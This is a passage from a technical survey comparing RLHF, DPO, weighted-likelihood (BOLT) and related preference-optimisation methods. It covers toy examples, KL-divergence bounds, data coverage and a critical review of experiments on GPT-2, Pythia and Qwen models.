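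RLHF does better only if β is small. Expanding J around θ = 0 shows that moving away from the reference policy increases J when β is below r/3. At r = 1 and β = 0.1, RLHF gives one of the good responses more than 99.9% of the time and almost never gives the other. Its J is 0.890, compared with 0.667 for DPO and 0.959 for π*. Weighted likelihood also stays at θ = 0, because π* gives the two good responses equal probability and the forward KL preserves that balance.

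The same restriction on the reward model reverses the ranking. If the reward model must give the bad response the average score of the two good ones, and the policy is unrestricted, the best fit gives all three the same score. RLHF then returns the reference policy, with J = 0.667 at β = 0.1. DPO fits the policy directly to the preferences and reaches 0.959.

When neither class is large enough, some of the constructions are artificial. In one of them, the policy class contains every distribution except π* itself, so DPO can get arbitrarily close to π* but its loss never attains a minimum. This is enough to prove that no general ranking exists, but it is little evidence of which method would perform better with real models.

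Sampling fresh pairs during training does not always help DPO. Shi and colleagues give a numerical case in which the policy class is too small and RLHF outperforms DPO even when DPO uses the PILAF sampler. The running example shows one reason. Every policy in the restricted class produces B and C in the ratio 3 to 2, so the ratio of A-B pairs to A-C pairs is the same whether they are sampled from the current policy or the reference policy. PILAF reweights pairs by their implicit gaps, but the gaps are equal for these two pairs, so DPO again ends at 1.331. With other classes, fresh samples change this ratio. When the reward and policy classes match, online DPO can outperform both RLHF and ordinary DPO.

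In language models, the policy is plausibly harder to represent than the reward, because a reward model scores a finished text while a policy must choose each token by accounting for everything that could follow. For the policy to equal π*, the probability it assigns to a token must reflect β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's continuations, so the policy has to capture both the reward and the behaviour of π_ref. Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the same size.

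Experiments with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model, tested the predictions on a dataset about harmful requests. An existing harmlessness classifier provided the oracle reward. The weak policy had the first half of its blocks frozen, and the weak reward model had only its last block and output layer trained. RLHF beat online DPO with the weak policy and the oracle reward. Online DPO did better with the full policy and the weak reward model, and also when both were weak.

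The results match the theory, but freezing layers can also make training harder, so the results do not isolate the effect of a limited model class. The definition of online DPO also assumes true preference labels for the policy's new samples. A weak reward model trained in advance does not have these labels, which may explain part of DPO's advantage.

Shi and colleagues also attribute the result of the 2023 sentiment experiment to a weak reward model. That cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat PPO trained on the true reward in that experiment.

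### Matching reward and policy classes

Developers often build the reward model from the same network as the policy, so the case where the two classes match matters in practice. In the running example, suppose the reward model must give B and C the same score. When fitted to reference pairs, it scores both 1.331 above A. RLHF then solves a two-option problem with that gap and gets θ = 1.331/β, the same as DPO. RLHF and DPO therefore differ in the first table only because RLHF had a better reward.

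If the reward class contains exactly the implicit rewards of the policy class, up to a constant per prompt, then fitting the reward model and running DPO are the same optimisation problem, so they find the same reward βh. KL-regularised reinforcement learning then returns the policy whose implicit reward is βh. This holds whether or not the policy class contains π*.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a version of this result for any dataset, finite or infinite. They assume exact optimisation and replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so the theorem involves no reference policy. Their matching reward class consists of the functions log π(y) for policies π in the policy class. Their second theorem adds a reference policy but assumes that the policy class contains the best unrestricted policies for the data. They need this assumption because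 DPO's implicit reward is log π − log π_ref, which may not equal the log-probability of any policy in the class. Shi and colleagues avoid the assumption by including π_ref in their definition of matching.

The theorem does not explain why two-stage training often works better in practice. Swamy and colleagues investigated this by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained the policy and the reward model from the same checkpoint on the same comparisons, and used DPO for both the one-stage and two-stage methods. In the two-stage version, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. This online version beat the one-stage version by 10 to 12 points when GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the gap stayed roughly constant when they used less preference data.

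Several explanations for the benefit of online training fitted the results poorly. Almost tripling the number of prompts in the online stage barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples merely make optimisation easier. An online round after DPO also improved the policy when all the original comparisons came from the supervised model, so the benefit did not depend on a wide range of training data. The ordinary reward model predicted held-out preferences more accurately than a policy used as its own reward model, even though both started from the same network.

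Their preferred explanation is that checking a summary is easier than writing one. A simple reward function can have a complicated optimal policy. If training finds simple functions more easily, first fitting a reward model narrows the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches all policies directly. A further theorem shows that RLHF is then equivalent to maximum likelihood over this smaller set. The theorem assumes that the policy class can represent the optimal policy for the fitted reward, and that the class of simple rewards contains the implicit reward of the best policy in the set.

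Two experiments tested the prediction that the advantage disappears when checking is no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, an online round improved the win rate by about one point at most. It gave no improvement when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a particular human-written summary. Both results fit the hypothesis but have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave less room for improvement, and a reward model that never sees the human-written summary cannot predict overlap with it well.

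The comparison also departs from the theorem because the online stage always labels the top-ranked of 25 summaries as the winner. These labels have no noise, which changes DPO's population optimum, so some of the advantage may come from a stronger push towards high-scoring summaries.

The explanation concerns finite data. Swamy and colleagues say that the gap should vanish with unlimited comparisons, because the comparisons would then determine the best policy without help from a simpler reward model. Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their sample-size result for sparse rewards. Neither argument implies that RLHF has a better population objective when the policy and reward classes match.

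### The mode-seeking argument of 2024

One earlier explanation for differences between DPO and RLHF is the direction of the KL divergence. Ji and colleagues argued in 2024 that a limited policy should minimise the reverse KL. If π* has several separate groups of good responses and the model can represent only one, minimising the reverse KL can concentrate the model's probability on a single group. The forward KL penalises any group that the model misses, so the model spreads its probability and may favour intermediate responses that π* rarely produces. They preferred the reverse-KL policy for generating text because it captures the main characteristics of π*.

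They also gave a reason to expect the problem in language models. π* is defined by a score for the whole text, and earlier work had proved that models that generate text token by token, as language models do, cannot represent every distribution defined this way.

Their method, EXO, uses the same two distributions over K sampled responses as generalised DPO but minimises the reverse KL between them, so its gradient approaches RLHF's as K grows. Comparing the two losses therefore mostly isolates the effect of the KL direction.

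For that comparison they repeated the 2023 sentiment task on IMDB film reviews, again with GPT-2-large and a classifier's score as the oracle reward. They evaluated checkpoints on 512 review openings, with four continuations each, and plotted the average oracle reward against the KL divergence from the reference policy. EXO achieved the highest reward at a given KL. Generalised DPO had a better curve with K = 4 than ordinary DPO had on pairs, but its curve became worse at K = 8. They attributed the decline to the forward KL, since more samples bring the loss closer to it.

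That reading is plausible but weakly supported. The evidence for the decline comes from two values of K in one task, and both methods used a fitted reward model, so errors in the reward could also have contributed. The second piece of evidence is a comparison of the trained policies with an estimate of π* on 256 sampled continuations of one opening. DPO gave too much probability to continuations that were rare under the reference policy, but this was ordinary DPO with two responses per prompt, to which the forward-KL theorem does not apply.

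The direction of the KL does not explain the results on other tasks either. PPO and EXO are both meant to minimise the reverse KL, so by this argument both should beat generalised DPO. They did on summarisation, but on a dialogue dataset GPT-4 preferred EXO's answers to the supervised model's 83.5% of the time, generalised DPO's 75.5% of the time and PPO's 66.5% of the time. Differences in optimisation were evidently large enough to outweigh any effect of the divergence.

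### The case for forward KL

The reverse-KL value identity implies that RLHF's solution has the highest J in its policy class. If J is exactly what matters, minimizing another divergence cannot give a better policy at the population level, so the forward KL needs a justification other than population-level J.

Weighted likelihood has the practical advantage of training on fixed, scored samples. Its loss is also convex for log-linear policy classes, like those in the examples above, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. RLHF's objective can have several maxima in the same class. In the example with rewards of r, r and 0, the objective has two maxima when β is small, and the starting point determines which good response the policy keeps.

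The other advantage is variety. Ji and colleagues grant that the forward KL preserves more of it, but they argue that variety is useful only among good responses and that the entropy term in the reverse KL already protects it. In the example, RLHF almost completely drops one of two equally good responses, which contradicts the second point. Weighted likelihood keeps both, but it gives the bad response a third of the time. Which policy is better depends on how people will use the model. RLHF's is clearly better for a single answer, but if a program can generate ten answers and filter out the bad ones, weighted likelihood's will supply both good answers 97% of the time.

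Weighted likelihood may also be good enough by RLHF's own standard, if a small forward KL implies a small loss in J. It does so when the trained policy never makes a response much more likely than π* does. Let t(y) = π(y)/π*(y). Since the average of t under π* is 1, the two divergences are

KL(π* || π) = E_π*[t − 1 − log t],

KL(π || π*) = E_π*[t log t − t + 1].

Both brackets are zero at t = 1 and positive elsewhere. If t never exceeds some K ≥ 1, the second bracket is at most 1 + log K times the first. For t above 1, this follows from t ≥ 1 + log t + (log t)²/2, and for t below 1 the second bracket is already the smaller one. Hence

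J(π*) − J(π) ≤ β (1 + log K) KL(π* || π).

For weighted likelihood in the running example, K is 1.69, the ratio for B. The bound is 1.523 × 0.0996 = 0.152, and the actual loss is 0.101.

Nobody can compute K for a real model, but known quantities limit it. If no two rewards for a prompt differ by more than R, then π* gives every response at least exp(−R/β) times its reference probability. If the trained policy also raises no response by more than a factor C over π_ref, then K is at most C exp(R/β), and

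J(π*) − J(π) ≤ (R + β + β log C) KL(π* || π).

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a small β, the loss is therefore little more than the forward KL, unless C is enormous. The bound also holds for an average over prompts if the same R and C hold for every prompt and the training loss includes the normaliser Z(x). Without Z(x), the training loss can be low even when divergences are large on prompts with little weight.

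Without the condition on C, a small forward KL does not guarantee a small loss in J, because the policy may give responses that π* almost never gives. Suppose a policy matches π* except that 1% of its output is nonsense to which π* gives a total probability of exp(−1000). The forward KL is only 0.010, because samples from π* practically never include the nonsense. The reverse KL is 9.9, and the loss in J is also 9.9 at β = 1. Almost all of that loss comes from the KL penalty. If rewards are bounded, a small forward KL keeps the mean reward close to that of π* even without a limit on C, because Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference by R √(KL(π* || π)/2), which is 0.07 here if R = 1.

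## When responses are missing from the data

Training may not find π* even when the policy class contains it, because the data may contain no information about some responses. Suppose annotators in the running example compare A with B infinitely many times but never see C.

### Comparisons that leave out a response

At β = 1, DPO matches the policy's preference to the oracle's on the only pair in the data. This requires h(B) − h(A) = 1, so

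π(B)/π(A) = (0.3/0.5) × e = 1.631.

The tilted policy has this ratio, but a policy can have the same ratio with any value of π(C). For example, the policy (0.00038, 0.00062, 0.999) has the same DPO loss as π*, and more comparisons of A with B would not distinguish the two. All these policies divide the remaining probability between A and B as π* does, so their J is between 0 and 0.753 lower than that of π*. The gap depends only on π(C) and is zero when π(C) is 0.529.

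| Method | What determines π(C) | π(C) | Loss in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, oracle reward | the true reward of C | 0.529 | 0 |
| RLHF, fitted reward | the score that the reward model happens to give C | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.753 |
| Weighted likelihood, samples of A and B only | the absence of C from the samples | 0 | 0.753 |
| DPO | nothing in the loss | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.753 |

RLHF with a fitted reward has the same gap as DPO, but it arises earlier, in the reward model. The comparisons determine the difference between the scores of A and B but not the score of C. If the reward model scores C the same as A, the optimal policy is (0.330, 0.538, 0.132), which loses 0.348. If it scores C ten points above A, the optimal policy gives C a probability of 99.97%.

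Weighted likelihood uses scores instead of comparisons, so its data has a gap when the samples don't include C. In that case, the objective has a definite optimum, (0.380, 0.620, 0).

The DPO loss does not determine π(C), so its value depends on the optimiser. With a free logit for each response, gradient descent from π_ref lowers A's logit by 0.5, raises B's by 0.5 and leaves C's unchanged. The result is (0.304, 0.496, 0.200), which loses 0.229. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so training on A and B also moves C. Because the loss leaves π(C) free, DPO can produce degenerate policies in which even preferred responses have almost no probability. According to *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Fisch and colleagues found in 2024 that this happens often.

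If the comparisons split the responses into several unlinked groups, DPO fixes the ratios within each group but not the total probability of each group. *Conditional Equivalence* therefore requires a connected comparison graph to extend its results from pairs to whole policies. With finite data, the graph's diameter, the largest number of steps between two responses, also matters because errors can add up along a chain of comparisons. A typical preference dataset has only a few responses per prompt, so nearly every possible text is unlinked, and the policy's behaviour on those texts depends on how the network generalises.

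### Coverage conditions

The KL penalty gives RLHF some protection that DPO lacks, because RLHF applies it to whatever the policy generates, including responses that nobody compared. Suppose the fitted rewards for a prompt span a range of at most R. The optimal policy must score at least as well as π_ref on the fitted objective, so its KL divergence from π_ref is at most R/β. The comparisons then only need to cover the responses that policies this close to π_ref would give, whereas DPO needs comparisons that link every response π_ref can give.

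Suppose the reward model's scores in the example must lie between 0 and 2. RLHF then gives C a probability between 0.053 and 0.529 at β = 1, and between 0.159 and 0.256 at β = 5. DPO can give C any probability from 0 to 1 at either value of β. RLHF's range is limited because the scores are bounded, and a similar bound on DPO's implicit rewards would have the same effect.

Sampling from the policy during training also helps DPO. Shi and colleagues credit Song and co-authors (2024), among others, with showing that online DPO works under milder coverage conditions than ordinary DPO. If the policy drifts towards C, new pairs start to include C, and their labels can correct the drift.

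### The 2026 conditional-equivalence argument

*Conditional Equivalence* proposes a different condition for DPO and RLHF to agree. For every pair in the data, π* must give the preferred response y_w a higher probability than the rejected response y_l. By the formula for π*, this condition fails if π_ref favours the worse response by log-odds of at least the reward gap divided by β. In the running example, it fails for B against A when β is above 1.96, for C against A above 2.18, and for C against B above 2.47.

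However, these failures do not distinguish the two methods when labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. At β = 5, π* ranks the responses in the wrong order, but it is still the only minimizer of the population DPO loss if the comparisons link all three responses.

The paper's proof of failure starts from π* and shows that slightly raising the policy's preference for y_w lowers the DPO loss. But the calculation counts only comparisons that y_w wins. Under Bradley–Terry, C loses to A 11.9% of the time. Raising the implicit reward gap between C and A from 2 to 2.5 lowers the loss on that pair by 0.048 if C always wins, but raises it by 0.012 with Bradley–Terry labels. With a fixed winner, the same step lowers the loss whether or not the paper's condition holds. DPO therefore differs here from RLHF on the oracle reward because the labels have no noise, not because of the quality of the reference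 policy.

The paper does identify a practical problem, which is that DPO's gradient on a pair can become very small before the policy starts to prefer the winner. If the log-odds of the winner against the loser are −47 under π_ref and β = 0.1, the factor that scales the gradient starts at 0.5 but has fallen to 0.009 by the time the two responses are equally likely. Training may stop before the policy reaches that point.

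Such gaps are common in the paper's data. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, the log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.69, and the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs. The exact share depends on the scale of the reward. The mean reward gap in the paper was only 0.02, or 0.20 after division by β. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 0.02 would mean that the better response wins 50.5% of the time.

The proposed remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds γ times the average log-odds of preferred against rejected responses to the RLHF objective. After an approximation, this gives the loss

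−log σ( β(h(y_w) − h(y_l)) − γ(1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l)) ).

The second term is a margin that the implicit reward gap must exceed. The paper proves that a large enough γ makes the optimal policy prefer the winner in every pair, so CPO changes the target instead of recovering π*. The margin is also very large for whole texts. If a response has probability e^(−100), the reciprocal of that probability is about 10^43. The γ of 0.25 used in the experiments therefore makes sense only if the implementation rescales the probabilities.

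With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark of user requests, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO 28.9%. In another test, the researchers first fine-tuned the reference policy on rejected responses from 20% of the data. With a newer judge, CPO then scored 27.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO 17.2%. A worse reference policy also makes π* worse, so DPO's low score is not evidence that DPO departs from RLHF.

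A more informative test used the original reference policy and replaced negative reference log-odds with zero in the DPO loss. This removes the supposed cause of the failure, but the model scored only 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO, so most of CPO's advantage must come from something else.

### Training on a stored set of responses

Finite sampling also leaves responses out of the data. A developer can sample and score a set S of responses in advance, then train on S with weighted likelihood. If the trained policy gives probability only to responses in S, we can calculate the smallest possible loss.

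Let π*(S) be the total probability of S under π*, and let π*(y|S) = π*(y)/π*(S) be the tilted policy restricted to S. Substituting π*(y) = π*(S) π*(y|S) into the reverse KL gives

KL(π || π*) = KL(π || π*(·|S)) + log(1/π*(S)).

The first term is zero when π is the restricted tilted policy, and the second does not depend on π. By the reverse-KL value identity, the smallest loss is therefore

β log(1/π*(S)).

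In the running example at β = 1, this is 0.753 if S contains only A and B, 0.345 if it contains only A and C, and 0.197 if it contains only B and C. More passes over the same data cannot reduce these values, as Shu and colleagues stress.

The formula is less useful for a real language model, which also gives probability to texts outside S. Any particular long text has a low probability, so the texts in S may have almost no probability under π* even when they include good solutions. The formula is more useful when all answers with the same outcome are counted as one response.

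### Rare successes and a low temperature

Suppose the reward is 1 if an answer passes a check and 0 if it fails, and a share p of the reference policy's samples pass. The tilted policy π* multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). If p = 1% and π* should pass 90% of the time, the odds must rise from 1/99 to 9, so exp(1/β) = 891 and β ≈ 0.147.

Each passing sample then has a weight of π*/π_ref = 0.9/0.01 = 90, and each failing sample has a weight of 0.1/0.99 = 0.101. Unequal weights make averages less precise. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would give about the same precision. With weights that average one, it is the number of samples divided by the mean squared weight:

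0.01 × 90² + 0.99 × 0.101² = 81.

A thousand samples are therefore worth about 12, because about ten passing answers carry 90% of the weight.

| β | Share that passes under π* | Effective sample size divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 1.36 |
| 0.2 | 60.0% | 36 |
| 0.147 | 90.0% | 81 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 99 |

Shu and colleagues prove that the reduction is at least the square of the target pass rate, divided by p. Any β that makes rare successes common under π* therefore causes this loss of precision.

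Lowering β also does nothing if no sample passes. With eight samples per prompt and p = 1%, all eight fail 92% of the time, and a 95% chance of at least one pass requires 299 samples. If all the samples fail, BOLT's estimate of Z is 1 and every wrong answer gets a weight of 1, so training reproduces the reference policy's mistakes on that prompt.

Shu and colleagues therefore also draw new responses from the trained policy after each round. They prove that, if every round reaches its exact target, this finds good responses more often than drawing the same number of samples from π_ref. At β = 1 and p = 1%, a hundred samples from π_ref contain no passing response 37% of the time. Four exact rounds of 25 samples each would reduce this to less than 0.1%.

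The first 25 samples contain no pass 78% of the time, a problem that the assumption of exact rounds leaves out. Training only on samples without a pass cannot make passes more likely, so the next round has no advantage unless the model learns something useful from other prompts. The paper's bound for inexact rounds subtracts the policy's deviation from the exact target, and here that deviation can cancel the whole gain.

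### The Qwen experiments

Shu and colleagues tested BOLT on Qwen language models. In their first comparison, they trained Qwen3-8B on the reference policy's answers, weighting each answer by either exp(r/β)/Z or the raw reward. They also ran GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that generates new answers throughout training. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K time | MATH accuracy | MATH time |
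|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.72% | | 55.80% | |
| Raw-reward weights | 89.23% | 6.96 hours | 58.36% | 14.31 hours |
| BOLT | 90.67% | 6.79 hours | 61.96% | 13.79 hours |
| GRPO | 90.01% | 45.35 hours | 61.37% | 55.68 hours |

BOLT matched GRPO's accuracy with 75–85% less training time, mainly because it generates and scores the answers before training starts. It beat raw-reward weights by 1.44 points on GSM8K and 3.60 on MATH.

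Shu and colleagues attribute this lead to BOLT having the correct target, but their theory predicts a higher J, not higher accuracy. With pass/fail rewards, the population target for raw-reward weights always gives a correct answer, so its accuracy should be at least as high as BOLT's. The lead must therefore come from finite data, the model's limits or how it generalises. One possible cause is that raw rewards give easy prompts more influence, while BOLT's normaliser weights all prompts equally. The experiments did not vary the normaliser and the exponential separately.

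A second set of experiments compared one round of sampling with a refreshed sampler. HumanEval is a set of programming problems. The table gives the accuracy of each method's best checkpoint.

| Model and test | Untrained | GRPO | BOLT, one round | BOLT, refreshed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 48.29% | 53.17% | 54.44% | 55.46% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 87.72% | 90.01% | 90.67% | 91.69% |
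| Qwen3.5-9B, GSM8K | 92.03% | 93.81% | 95.12% | 96.39% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, HumanEval | 89.39% | 90.75% | 92.39% | 94.13% |

With one round of samples, Qwen3-8B levelled off at 90.67% accuracy after 20,000 steps. The other models peaked and then declined. For example, Qwen3-0.6B fell from 54.44% at 5,000 steps to 51.78% at 9,000. A fixed set of responses explains why accuracy stops improving but not why it falls. The fall looks more like overfitting. Refreshing the samples raised the best accuracy by 1.0 to 1.7 points, although two of the refreshed runs also declined after their peak.

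These are all single runs, and the refreshed versions had a different sampling budget from the one-round versions. The paper also reports a separate single-GPU run of one-round BOLT with Qwen3-0.6B, whose accuracy differed from the main run's by up to 1.8 points at the same step. That is more than the gain from refreshing on that model. The refreshed versions did better in all four comparisons, which is encouraging, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

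### How many comparisons each method needs

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compared how quickly RLHF and DPO improve with more data. In their setting, the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features, and the logarithm of the policy is a weighted sum of d_P features, up to a normaliser. The labels follow Bradley–Terry, and both methods optimise exactly. The researchers measure the shortfall in mean reward from the best unregularised policy, so both bounds include a cost of regularisation that remains with unlimited data. With n comparisons, the remaining parts are of order

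- √(d_R/n) for RLHF;
- d_P/(βn) for DPO.

With 100 features for each method and 10,000 comparisons, RLHF's error term is 0.1, ignoring constants. DPO's is 0.01 at β = 1, 0.1 at β = 0.1 and 1 at β = 0.01. If β is about √(d_P/n), DPO's term is also about √(d_P/n), and the method with fewer features to learn has the smaller error.

At a fixed β, RLHF can also achieve the faster rate on J, so the different powers of n do not show that DPO learns faster. An error of ε in the fitted reward changes log-probabilities by about ε/β, which gives a KL divergence of order (ε/β)² and a loss in J of order ε²/β. Since ε² is of order d_R/n, the loss is of order d_R/(βn). If the reward and the policy use the same features and no limit on the parameters binds, the two classes match, so both methods return the same policy from the same data.

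Both bounds also include a coverage factor, which grows when the comparisons contain little information about some combination of features. If each response has its own feature and annotators never compare C, the factor is 1/√λ for both methods, where λ is a small constant that keeps the factor finite. Both bounds are then almost uninformative, as expected when the data don't determine π(C).

In the sparse-reward construction of Shi and colleagues, where only k of d features matter, the methods differ even when both models are large enough, because DPO's training can distort the simple structure of the reward. The rates given earlier were d/n for DPO and k log d / n for RLHF, but their summary of results also includes a weaker RLHF bound of √(k log d / n). For d = 10,000, k = 10 and 100,000 comparisons, again ignoring constants, DPO's error is at least 0.1 and the weaker RLHF bound is 0.03.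 Beyond about 1.1 million comparisons, the weaker bound is above DPO's, so it cannot show that RLHF has an advantage. RLHF also needs a reward-fitting method that looks for sparse solutions, because ordinary maximum likelihood would estimate all d weights.
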